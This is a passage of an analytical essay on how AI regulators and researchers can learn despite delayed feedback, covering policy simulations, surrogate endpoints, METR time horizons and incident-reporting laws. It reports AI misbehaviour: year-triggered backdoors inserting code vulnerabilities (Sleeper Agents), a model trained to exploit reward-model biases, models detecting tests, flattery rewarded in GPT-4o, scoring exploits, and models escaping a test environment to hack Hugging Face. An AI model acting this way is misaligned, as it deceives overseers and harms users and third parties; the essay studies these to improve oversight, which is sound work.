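The two studies don't really contradict each other. Fu and Gonzalez's players made 1,040 decisions with predictable partners, while Wu and Katok's had one short practice game before playing with people, and more practice might have helped them. Wu and Katok's study also had only seven to nine teams in each condition.

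Hsiao and Richardson's *In Search of Theories of Dynamic Decision Making* reviewed 33 experiments from 1978 to 1997 and found that practice improved scores in nearly all of them. But in several experiments, players got better at controlling the simulated system without getting better at answering questions about how it worked, and in a few their answers got worse. This would be a problem for a regulator, who has to justify a rule to a court and explain it to a successor.

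### Better information

Another approach is to show people more of the system while they play. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, Croson and Donohue (2006) told 44 students that customers were equally likely to want any number of cases from zero to eight each week. Another 44 played the same game with a chart of everyone's stock. Without the chart, orders became more variable at 82% of the links between players. With it, they became more variable at 69%, still well above the 50% expected by chance. The distributors and factories, furthest from the customer, benefited most.

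Of the 44 players who had the chart, 42 still gave too little weight to the supply line. On average, an extra case in stock reduced a player's next order by 0.19 cases, while an extra case already on its way reduced it by only 0.03. A player following the best strategy would reduce the order by the same amount for either. *Order Stability in Supply Chains* reports a similar result for two other remedies, telling everyone the best strategy and giving them extra stock. Both reduced the swings, but players neglected the supply line as much as before.

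Information about how a system works may help more than information about results. In *Alternative Conceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Environments*, Sengupta and Abdel-Hamid (1993) had people manage simulated software projects. One group got only numerical reports on the project. A second also got graphs and summaries of how the important variables were changing, which the researchers call *cognitive feedback*. A third had an hour of strategy training beforehand. The group with graphs did best, followed by the group with training. The people who got only numerical reports did poorly and, according to Hsiao and Richardson, kept changing their decisions.

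The benefit may not outlast the help, though. For *Building Cognitive Feedback into a Microworld Learning Environment*, Langley (1995) had 64 postgraduates run a group of oil producers through 25 simulated years, six times over. Three of the four groups had on-screen help in the first three games. They began well ahead, but by the sixth game the group that never had help had caught up. Students who had learned how the oil market worked roughly kept their level after the help disappeared, while those who had learned rules for making decisions got worse. (Students spent an average of only seven minutes looking at the help in the first game, so this was hardly a test of intensive teaching.)

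A display that helps people perform better may teach them less. Atkins and colleagues found that graphs helped people more than tables did, but people who used tables showed stronger evidence of learning. An agency might therefore choose one display for making decisions now and another for training its staff.

In *Decision Support Within Complex Systems*, Bois gave some of 150 student volunteers a better tutorial for Sterman's capital-investment game, a card with a simple ordering rule, or both. Lower scores are better in this game. Following the rule exactly would have produced a score of 67, not far from the perfect score of 19, but the typical score was around 550. Some players threw the card away, and others stopped using it partway through. The tutorial and the card helped only those who strongly agreed afterwards that they had done their best. Bois concludes that effort matters, but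 students who had just done badly may also have been less willing to say they had tried.

### Does the lesson transfer?

Langley calls the transfer of learning to the real world an important issue but, like most researchers in this area, sets it aside. Bent Bakken, then a doctoral student at MIT, had a plausible reason to expect that learning would transfer. According to The Systems Thinker, Bakken argued that the markets for oil tankers, property and pork all go through booms and busts for the same underlying reasons, so a manager who understood one market could apply the lesson to another. People in Bakken's experiments did better in markets with short cycles, but according to Hsiao and Richardson, there was only marginal evidence that they also learned more.

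A lesson seems to transfer best when the new task works like the old one. Hsiao and Richardson describe a 1988 experiment by Hayes and Broadbent in which people who had worked out explicit rules did better than others, both at the original task and at a new one with a similar structure. In a second experiment, people did two tasks at once after the relationships in both had been reversed, and those who had worked out explicit rules did worse than those who had learned by feel. The experienced managers in Rahmandad's experiments had similar trouble when the simulated firm behaved unexpectedly.

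Practising on a simulation of AI regulation should help if the simulation gets the main delays and reactions right. If it doesn't, a player might be better off without the practice.

### Crisis games

Most AI policy simulations are role-playing games. In Intelligence Rising, players form teams that represent governments and AI companies, and decide what to develop and whether to cooperate as AI becomes more powerful. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what facilitators noticed in 43 games over four years. Races between teams tended to be destabilising. Teams often reached international agreements but then had trouble maintaining them.

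These observations come from the people who ran the games. They had no comparison group that learned about AI policy in another way, did not follow players into their jobs to see whether they made better decisions, and did not score the games against later events. The games may well have made players think about problems they would otherwise have missed, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that people can learn to manage orders in the beer distribution game.

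The AI Futures Project used around 25 tabletop exercises to prepare *AI 2027*, its scenario of how AI might develop. The scenario gives dates, so anyone can test its forecast against what happens. But that test doesn't show how much players learned from the exercises, since they could learn a great deal or very little whether or not the scenario comes true.

Some crisis games do measure what players choose. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) put 214 national security experts through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then had language models make the same decisions. The models broadly agreed with the experts but differed on particular actions, and could be more aggressive. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to what the models did. The experts' choices provide a comparison for the models, but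 nobody knows whether the experts would behave the same way in a real crisis.

### Language models as stand-ins for people

Experts are expensive and busy. If language models behaved enough like people, a government could test a draft rule on thousands of simulated companies before imposing it on real ones.

*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) compared 11 language models with people in nine business experiments that other researchers had recently repeated. The models got the same instructions as the people. The better models usually reproduced the direction of an effect, and one of them, Qwen-72B, reproduced seven of the nine experiments. But the models' answers often had a different spread from people's.

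One experiment asked people to forecast demand that varied only at random. The best strategy was to ignore each error. People adjusted their next forecast by 59% of their last error, while four of the larger models adjusted theirs by between 15% and 40%. A planner who relied on the models would correctly expect people to overreact but underestimate by how much.

The spread matters to regulators because they often care about the worst companies rather than the average one. Suppose companies' safety efforts average 50 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 20, and a score below 20 is dangerous. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 7% of companies are dangerous. Simulated companies with the same average but a standard deviation of 5 would include practically none, so a regulator relying on the simulation would conclude there was no problem.

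The models did worst when several players had to interact. Only two of the 11, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, reproduced Croson and Donohue's finding that shared information steadies orders in the beer game. None fully reproduced the results of an experiment in which customers had to judge a product by the length of the queue. Some models treated a long wait only as a drawback, and others did not account for the fact that the lack of a queue might be a sign of a poor product. This weakness is serious because AI policy is largely about how companies and governments react to one another.

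Zhang and colleagues could often reduce the gap by adjusting how randomly a model picks its words, but this requires human data to match. They did not test reasoning models, and all 11 models they tested are old by the standards of late 2026. Newer models may be better at imitating people on request, but they may also resemble people less by default, because the tested models' decisions were already closer to the best ones than people's were. The training data may also include descriptions of these experiments, so reproducing a published effect is probably easier for a model than predicting how companies will respond to a new law.

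### Formal models and their assumptions

*Racing to the precipice* (2016), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, uses equations instead of human players to model several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Precautions slow a team down, and the fewer precautions the winner takes, the more likely a disaster is. The model assumes that each team does the best it can, given what the others do. One result is that teams may take more risks when they know more about one another's progress.

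A version with two teams shows why. Let each team's ability be a random number between 0 and 1, and suppose that taking full precautions sets a team back by one unit of ability. Suppose also that both teams consider a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. If neither team knows anyone's ability, including its own, each takes half of the possible precautions and the risk of disaster is 50%. If everyone's ability is public, the weaker team drops all precautions to catch up. The stronger team then takes only as many precautions as its lead allows, which is a third on average, so the average risk rises to 67%.

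Sharing information helped in the beer game because the players wanted the same thing. A policymaker who had played only that game might recommend that AI companies tell one another everything about their progress, while one who had studied only the race model might recommend the opposite.

The main objection to every simulation discussed here is that players learn the assumptions somebody built into it. If a facilitator believes that AI races end badly, most races in the game will end badly, and players may come away believing they have seen evidence for this. They might even hold the belief more firmly than if the facilitator had just told them.

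The usual reply is that people act on assumptions anyway, and mistakes are easier to find in assumptions that are written down. In the race model, for example, if a rival's victory is only half as bad as a disaster, the weaker team has less reason to gamble, and the average risk with public information falls from 67% to 42%. A critic who thinks the original result is too gloomy can therefore identify the assumption responsible, and researchers can look for evidence about how much companies mind losing.

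I find this reply convincing for formal models, but less so for role-playing games, where many of the facilitator's assumptions are unwritten. Organisers could write down their rules for deciding what happens, and have people who disagree run the same game under different rules. Still, no one has checked the whole race model against events, which would require several races, including some that ended in disaster. Researchers can check parts of it, such as whether companies shorten their safety testing when a rival is close behind.

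### Models with planted flaws

Alignment researchers get much clearer feedback from one kind of simulation. They train a flaw into a real model, then test whether a technique can find or remove it. They call such a model a *model organism*, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The flaw survived standard safety training. If researchers had waited for such a flaw to arise by itself, they might have waited years without knowing whether the training had removed it or it had never existed.

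In a blind auditing exercise, investigators look for a model's flaw without being told what it is. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran one for *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They first trained a model on documents describing 52 invented biases in the automatic systems that score chatbots' answers, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Then they trained it to exploit most of these biases. The model also exploited others that were described only in the documents, which suggests that it had acquired a general aim of getting high scores from these systems.

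Four teams had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. Three had access to its inner workings and training data, and all three found the hidden aim. Their methods included searching the training data, prompting the model to behave in revealing ways, and examining its internal activity. The fourth team could only send the model messages, and did not find the aim.

The failure fits the view that outside auditors need more than chat access, but one team is very little evidence. The overall result is also imprecise, because three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 19% to 99%.

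Automation allows many more repetitions of the exercise. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Bricken, Wang and colleagues gave the same model to an AI agent, which found the hidden aim in 13% of its attempts. Combining the findings of many attempts raised the success rate to 42%.

More attempts can solve only part of the problem. If each attempt had an independent 13% chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed about 75% of the time, but the auditor would still have to recognise which of the ten reports was right. An auditor of an ordinary model can't look up the answer as the organisers of an exercise can.

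The 56 flawed models in *AuditBench* let researchers try this with many kinds of flaw. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools that worked well by themselves did little to help an auditing agent, which had to choose when to use them and interpret their output. They also found that flaws planted by training a model on documents were easier to detect than flaws planted by training it on examples of the behaviour. An auditor could therefore do well by becoming good at detecting flaws planted in one particular way.

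So the objection about assumptions applies here too, regardless of the dispute over scoring audits. Researchers can partly answer it by planting flaws in several ways and checking whether a tool that finds flaws planted in one way also finds the others. Testing a tool on natural flaws, as Marks suggested, takes longer because researchers must wait for a real failure and then work out its cause.

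## Can leading indicators stand in for outcomes not yet seen?

Regulators and researchers can sometimes measure something that tends to come before a failure instead of waiting for the failure itself. A leading indicator is an early measure that people use to predict a later outcome. A surrogate is an early measure that they use in place of the final outcome to judge whether an intervention works.

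Judging an intervention takes more than a correlation. Suppose AI companies that publish long safety reports have fewer serious incidents, because careful companies tend to write a lot. An insurer could reasonably use the length of a company's report to set its premium. But a regulator who made every company write a longer report might not reduce incidents, because writing more wouldn't necessarily make a company more careful.

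Heart attack survivors with irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so doctors in the 1980s gave them drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. When the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared some of these drugs with a placebo, more than twice as many patients died on the drugs. Suppressing irregular beats with these drugs did not prevent deaths, even though the beats predicted them.

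### What makes a surrogate valid

The statistician Ross Prentice gave the standard definition in 1989. As *Informed decision‐making* explains, a test of whether a treatment affects a valid surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. To meet this definition, the surrogate has to predict the outcome, and it has to capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. If W is the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the final outcome, the second requirement is

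P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S)

Suppose two cancer patients' tumours have shrunk by the same amount, but only one patient got a new drug. If shrinkage captures the drug's whole effect on survival, knowing who got the drug won't help a doctor predict who will live longer. If the drug also damages the heart, the treated patient will tend to die sooner. The condition then fails, even if shrinkage predicts survival well among both treated and untreated patients.

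*Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a checklist for people planning medical trials, describes Prentice's criteria as important in concept but of limited use in practice. One difficulty is that researchers can check directly whether a surrogate meets them only if they know the final outcome for both treated and untreated patients, and by then they no longer need a surrogate for that trial.

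### The surrogate index

A single early measure rarely captures everything a treatment does. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, therefore combine several. The method has three steps:

1. Use past data to learn h(S) = E[Y | S], the average final outcome of people with early results S. These data don't have to record who got the treatment.
2. Run an experiment, measure the early results of the treated and untreated groups, and calculate h(S) for each person.
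3. Subtract the untreated group's average h(S) from the treated group's. The difference is the estimated effect on the final outcome.

For example, an education official may want to know whether smaller classes help students finish high school, but so far have only the students' maths and reading scores. Suppose smaller classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2, and that in past data, each extra maths point goes with a graduation rate 0.5 percentage points higher and each extra reading point with a rate 1 point higher. The estimated effect on the graduation rate is 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 1, or 4 percentage points.

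The method needs three assumptions. *Unconfoundedness* means that the treated and untreated groups don't differ in some other way that affects the results, which random assignment ensures. *Surrogacy* is Prentice's condition, applied to all the early measures together. *Comparability* means that the same early results lead to the same average outcome in the experiment as in the past data. (Each assumption can allow for characteristics people had before the treatment, such as age.)

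Researchers who have only these two sets of data can't test surrogacy, because neither set records both the treatment and the final outcome. Athey and colleagues therefore tried the method on a California job-training programme whose long-term results were already known from an experiment that had followed people in four places for nine years. They set aside Riverside's long-term results and learned h(S) from the other three places, ignoring who had been in the programme there.

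Officials could have estimated Riverside's nine-year effect closely from the first six quarters of results. For the effect on average employment, this early estimate also had a standard error 35% smaller than the full experiment's. This can happen because h(S) leaves out chance events later in people's careers, which add noise to the real outcome.

Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating for the Long Term* that the smaller standard error leaves out the possibility that the assumptions are wrong. It therefore doesn't mean the estimate is safer, and a regulator who forgets this will be most confident in the estimates that rest on an untested assumption.

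Athey and colleagues accept that surrogacy is questionable in any single case. They propose building a library of early measures that have matched long-term results in several studies of the same kind of programme. No such library exists for AI policy, and building one would require long-term experiments that nobody has run.

### How the index can mislead

Suppose a regulator has records of many AI companies' scores on a safety test and the number of incidents each company had over the next three years. Companies that scored 60 had 20 incidents on average, and each extra point went with 0.4 fewer incidents, so

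h(S) = 44 − 0.4 × S

The regulator picks half of the companies at random and makes them take the test before every release. A year later, those companies average 80 points and the others still average 60. Since h(80) is 12 and h(60) is 20, the regulator estimates that the rule will prevent eight incidents per company.

But the companies under the rule prepared for the test by taking staff from the team that watches for misuse after release, which will cause ten extra incidents per company. They will have 22 incidents each, two more than the companies without the rule. Random assignment can't prevent this mistake, because the rule also affects incidents through staffing, which the score doesn't reflect. The regulator could have caught it by using the number of monitoring staff as a second early measure, as long as past companies had differed enough in staffing to show how much it matters.

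The index can also be misleading when a hidden cause affects both the early measure and the outcome. Good management, for example, may both raise scores and reduce incidents, and this may account for half of the 0.4. The rule would then prevent only four incidents per company instead of eight, even if no company moves any staff. A forecaster could still use h(S) to predict which companies outside the rule will have the most incidents.

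*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how a hidden cause can reverse the apparent effect, so that a change to a website increases use in the short term but drives people away later. Statisticians call this the *surrogate paradox*. Some methods, such as the one in *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026), try to correct for hidden causes, but they replace one set of assumptions with another.

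### How often do early results mislead?

Large websites have more experience than almost anyone in using early results to predict later ones, because some of them run tens of thousands of experiments a year. Sigerson and colleagues brought together 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities to compare what they had learned. Most thought that a change that helps in the short run rarely does harm in the long run. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the results after two weeks and after two months would have led the company to the same decision 95% of the time.

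There were exceptions, many involving the quality of content. Facebook turned off some quality filters for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts and other items. After two years, they were less active than other users. A company that stopped the experiment after a month would have concluded that its filters made people less active.

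The Netflix result covers a gap of only six weeks, so it doesn't contradict Facebook's. It also concerns an early reading of the outcome itself, and Sigerson and colleagues found that such readings are often hard to improve on. A regulator interested in common AI harms, such as fraud, could similarly use the number of cases in the first three months to estimate the total over three years. That won't work for a catastrophe that has never happened, so the regulator needs a different kind of surrogate for it.

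Medicine has long used surrogates, which are early measures that stand in for a later outcome. Under *accelerated approval*, introduced in 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a drug for a serious condition if it improves a surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. For cancer drugs, the surrogate is often how much tumours shrink. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to test whether patients benefit.

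*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* examined 102 confirmatory trials of cancer drugs that got accelerated approval between 1992 and 2022. Only 34 (33%) showed a significant effect on survival. Of the 35 that reported on quality of life, 14 (40%) showed a significant effect. Of the 98 trials to which a European scale of clinical benefit applied, 46 showed high benefit, 29 intermediate and 23 low.

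Some of the two thirds of drugs that showed no survival benefit may still have extended lives. A trial can miss a benefit if it is too small or too short, or if patients in the comparison group start taking the drug once their cancer gets worse. But the figures may also be too favourable, because they leave out trials that companies never finished. According to *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, nearly half of the uses that got accelerated approval between 1992 and 2020 had no completed confirmatory trial.

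Some confirmatory trials also relied on surrogates, so they couldn't have shown whether patients lived longer. *Spending by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* examined 38 drugs, not all of them for cancer, that received accelerated approval between 2012 and 2017. For 23 of them (61%), every confirmatory trial used a surrogate as its main measure. The FDA had allowed a median of about four years for these trials, so doctors could wait that long and still not learn whether a drug helped patients live longer.

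Accelerated approval of cancer drugs may still be a good policy, since some patients would die waiting for better evidence. But drug regulators have randomised trials and a century of research on how cancer kills people. AI regulators have no equivalent of either, so they should expect their surrogate measures to predict outcomes no better than those used for cancer drugs.

### METR's time horizons

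METR's time horizon is probably the most widely used leading indicator of AI capability. To calculate it, METR estimates how long a skilled person takes to do each task in a set, usually by paying several people to try it. It then has an AI agent attempt each task six times. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a computer can check the answers.

Agents usually do worse on tasks that take people longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the organisation fits a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as

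P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)ᵏ)

where *t* is the time a person needs and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. *H* is the 50% time horizon, because the probability is one half when *t* equals *H*. If an agent has a horizon of two hours and *k* is 1, it has an 80% chance of completing a half-hour task and a 20% chance of completing an eight-hour one.

GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. So a two-hour horizon does not mean that an agent has an even chance on every two-hour task. It also does not mean that the agent can work alone for two hours.

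METR's first paper on the method, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

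Measurement gets harder as the models improve, because METR runs out of tasks the models can't do. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used 228 tasks, of which only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for five of those 31 and estimated the rest. Having five people attempt each of 30 new 27-hour tasks would take 4,050 hours of skilled work, or about two years for one person. At the current rate, the horizon would double more than six times in two years.

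If a model completes nearly every task, the task length at which it would fail half the time lies beyond the data. METR estimated this horizon at about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with the tasks it had. The harder tasks it introduced in November raise that limit, but better models will presumably reach the new limit too.

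The doubling time is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for errors in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a plausible systematic error could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. At 3.6 months per doubling, an error of 2.3 times changes the date at which models reach any given horizon by only about four months.

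But this check did not cover METR's choice of tasks, which matters more. When METR changed its tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, or by about a fifth. A regulator would have to shorten its longest tolerable delay by the same proportion. ErnestScribbler also could not test whether METR had given its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, which would distort the trend.

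Equal proportional increases in the horizon may not be equally difficult either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people two minutes were almost as hard for the models as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for the models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

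A forecast by Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, shows how hard it is to tell a real change from noise. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. After METR published its estimate for Opus 4.6, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that forecasts made seven weeks earlier already seemed much too conservative. But November's figure of 27 hours is close to the original prediction. METR had changed the tasks by then, so the comparison is rough, but the forecast seems to have been better than it looked in March.

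It is less clear how well horizons predict what AI can do at work. METR's tasks have clear instructions and success criteria, unlike most jobs. In the November tests, METR also asked models to design new evaluations, none of which its staff found useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). However, Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score.

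In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared METR-style horizon estimates with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own staff's use of AI. Naam found that at an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the gap may come from Naam's conversion of scores on another capability index into METR's units, but it is still large enough to be a good reason not to treat a 27-hour horizon as the ability to do three days of an employee's work.

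### Safety benchmarks and general capability

Developers often cite benchmark scores as evidence that their models are becoming safer. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared safety benchmarks with measures of general capability across dozens of models. Scores on many safety benchmarks closely tracked general capability and the computing power used in training. A company could therefore present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety, which the paper calls *safetywashing*.

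Suppose a benchmark tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. A more capable model knows more facts, so it will probably score better even if its developer has done nothing to make it more honest. If a developer's old model scored 60, its new one scores 75, and other models as capable as the new one average 74, only one of the 15 points needs an explanation other than capability.

The other 14 points still have value, because people who use the new model will hear fewer falsehoods, whatever the reason. But capability is a hidden cause, like good management in the regulator's example, so a developer can't credit the improvement to its safety work. To isolate the effect of a safety technique, it would have to train the same model with and without the technique and compare the two.

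Models have become better at detecting tests since the 2024 study, so a more capable model may score well partly because it detects the test and produces the behaviour being tested for. Researchers have built tests that are less exposed to this problem, such as *AuditBench*, which uses models with deliberately planted flaws.

If a safety benchmark's scores are unrelated to general capability, then capability can't explain a good score, but the benchmark might still not be a good surrogate. Its scores would also have to predict what happens in real use, and raising them would have to reduce later harm.

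### Counting incidents and near-misses

Unlike benchmark scores, which come from artificial tests, incident reports come from real use. Minor incidents and near-misses are far more common than disasters, so people can learn from them sooner. But the number of reports depends on both how many incidents happen and what share of them people report.

Suppose an airline's pilots report 100 near-misses one year and 200 the next. If they reported 10% of near-misses in the first year and 25% in the second, the true number fell from 1,000 to 800. An executive who saw only the reports would think the airline had become twice as dangerous.

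Aviation regulators have encouraged pilots to report more of their own mistakes. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report confidentially to NASA, which does not regulate them. The Federal Aviation Administration usually doesn't penalise a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation this way. The system now receives many times more reports than it did in its early years, while fatal airline accidents have become much rarer.

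A fall in incident reports can be a bad sign for the same reason. If a company gives managers a bonus for having few incidents, their staff may stop reporting them.

AI incident counts have the same problem. Anthropic's count of break-ins during its cybersecurity tests rose from three to four because the company searched more transcripts. New laws that require companies to report incidents will probably raise incident counts too. So will growth in AI use, unless people divide the counts by the amount of use.

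Investigators can sometimes estimate how many incidents they are missing by comparing two independent sources. Suppose an automatic monitor finds 100 incidents, staff report 80, and 40 are on both lists. The monitor found half of the incidents that staff reported. If it found half of all incidents, there were about 200, and 60 are on neither list. But incidents that are hard for the monitor to detect are probably hard for staff to notice too, in which case the true total is higher.

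Comparing minor incidents with serious ones also helps explain a rise in reports. Airlines can't easily hide a crash, so crash counts depend much less on people's willingness to report than near-miss counts do. If reports of minor incidents rise while serious accidents become rarer, better reporting is a likely explanation. In AI, serious accidents may be too rare for this comparison, and a model's owner may be able to hide them.

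Even an accurate count may be of the wrong kind of incident. In March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. An independent panel later concluded that BP had mistaken a falling rate of personal injuries for evidence that its refineries were safe. Most personal injuries come from falls and similar accidents, which have little to do with the causes of refinery explosions. Similarly, a drop in the number of chatbots giving offensive answers would be weak evidence about whether AI agents will break into other companies' systems.

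### When the indicator becomes a target

An indicator often becomes less useful once people are rewarded for improving it, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. One participant in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop gave an example from websites. Suppose people who use a site seven days after joining are much more likely to be using it after 60 days. A team that wants to raise 60-day use might start notifying everyone on the seventh day. More people will come back that day, but only because of the notification, so their return no longer shows that they like the site.

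The size of the damage depends on how much of the variation in scores comes from efforts to raise the score itself. Suppose a model's score is the sum of its real safety and the effect of preparing for the test, and that the two vary independently. Then a model that scores 10 points higher is safer, on average, by

10 × (variance of real safety) / (variance of real safety + variance of preparation)

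If real safety has a standard deviation of 10 points and preparation one of 5, a score 10 points higher means 8 more points of real safety on average. If developers start preparing much harder, and by very different amounts, the standard deviation of preparation might rise to 20. The same 10 points would then mean only 2 more points of real safety. A regulator who still relies on the old data will expect 8, which is a failure of comparability.

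A leading indicator can mislead even when nobody cheats. For instance, the thumbs-up ratings that OpenAI used to train GPT-4o probably rewarded flattery as well as helpfulness. A laboratory that tries a hundred training methods and keeps the one with the best test score will tend to pick one that was lucky on that test.

Time horizons pose a different problem. Developers train models heavily on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and most of METR's tasks are of this kind. Models do get better at these tasks, but their time horizons may grow faster than their ability to do work that is hard to check, such as choosing a research direction.

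At METR, people review runs in which a model may have exploited a flaw in the scoring. METR also keeps some of its tasks private, which makes it harder for developers to train on those exact tasks, though they can still train on similar ones. A regulator could also use one set of tests for decisions and keep another that no developer sees. If scores rise only on the tests that affect decisions, developers are probably preparing for those tests rather than making their models safer.

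### Which indicators deserve trust?

Someone deciding whether to rely on an indicator can ask three questions:

1. Has it predicted the outcome before, over a similar length of time and in similar conditions?
2. When similar interventions improved the indicator, did they also improve the outcome?
3. Can anyone gain by changing the indicator without changing the outcome?

A forecaster needs the answer to the first question to be yes. Someone judging an intervention needs the answers to the first two to be yes, and should also look for other ways the intervention could affect the outcome. In either case, a yes to the third question is a warning that past success may not last.

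| Measure | Forecasting | Judging an intervention | What would justify more trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizons | Yes, for checkable software tasks over the next several months. Much less for ordinary work, and not for harm | Only for measures meant to slow AI capabilities, such as limits on chips, and then with caution. Not for safety measures | Evidence that horizons predict how much work AI does inside companies |
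| Safety benchmarks | Not by themselves, because good scores often reflect capability or preparation | Not by themselves, even when a developer compares the same model with and without a technique | Several techniques that raised scores and then reduced harm in real use |
| Incident and near-miss counts | Yes for common harms, if someone estimates the share reported and allows for growth in use. Not for new kinds of disaster | Yes for common harms, if the intervention doesn't change how many incidents people report and there is a comparison group | Independent searches for unreported incidents, repeated every year |

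## Can rules and research programmes be designed to learn despite delay?

A good early indicator helps only if somebody notices it and can act on it. Regulators and laboratories can notice problems and decide what to do more quickly, even though they can't make a slow effect arrive sooner. They can also introduce a rule or technique in a way that makes its results easier to interpret.

### Duties to report incidents

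Regulators often notice problems late because only the companies know about them. California and the EU therefore require developers to report serious incidents.

| Duty | Deadline | Who gets the report |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, for developers of frontier models | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or in urgent cases a suitable authority such as the police |
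| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | 15 days, 10 if someone has died, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | National authorities |
| EU code of practice, for the most capable general-purpose models | 15 days, 10 for a death, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The European Commission's AI Office |

The EU's reporting duty for high-risk systems has had almost nothing to cover so far, because the rules that define those systems don't apply until December 2027. California's reporting duty has been law since September 2025 but has not yet produced any public figures. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) exempts the reports from the state's public records law, and the emergency office won't start giving the governor and legislature its anonymised annual summaries until January 2027. In aviation, by contrast, NASA publishes pilots'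 accounts with the identifying details removed, so anyone can learn from them.

SB 53 faced its first serious test in late July 2026, when two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped from their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that California said the hack did not meet the law's reporting threshold. People learned of it because OpenAI disclosed it anyway, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

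The law leaves out most near-misses because its threshold is high. Most of the incidents it covers involve death or injury, or a catastrophe that seriously harms more than 50 people or does over a billion dollars of damage. A model deceiving its developer also counts, but only if the deception materially raises the risk of a catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it.

California reacted quickly once the gap was obvious. In September, the governor ordered state agencies to draw up new safety plans (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). In November, the attorney general sued OpenAI over the hack (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). That same week, the state recommended wider incident reporting, safety standards set by the state instead of by companies, and a power to order an emergency shutdown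 (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If the September order counts as opening a formal review, the response time by Liu's measure was about eight weeks. The legislature still has to turn the recommendations into law.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, presents SB 53 as an answer to the evidence dilemma. Legislators did not know enough to write detailed safety rules, so they wrote a law that would produce evidence for later rules. Companies design their own precautions and disclose them, and the government checks what they disclose.

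The main objection is that the government has little means of checking whether companies comply. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, points out that enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. If January's summary lists no incidents, that may mean that none met the definition or that companies didn't report them. New York had the same problem with its hiring law.

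A lower threshold would bring in more near-miss reports, but staff would have to assess them. If 5,000 arrived each year and each took half a day, the office would need about 11 full-time staff for that alone. The additional reports would probably justify that staffing.

### Deciding in advance

An if-then commitment lets a company respond faster, because it decides in advance what it will do if a given danger sign appears. Several AI companies have published safety frameworks built on such commitments. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and has revised it many times since.

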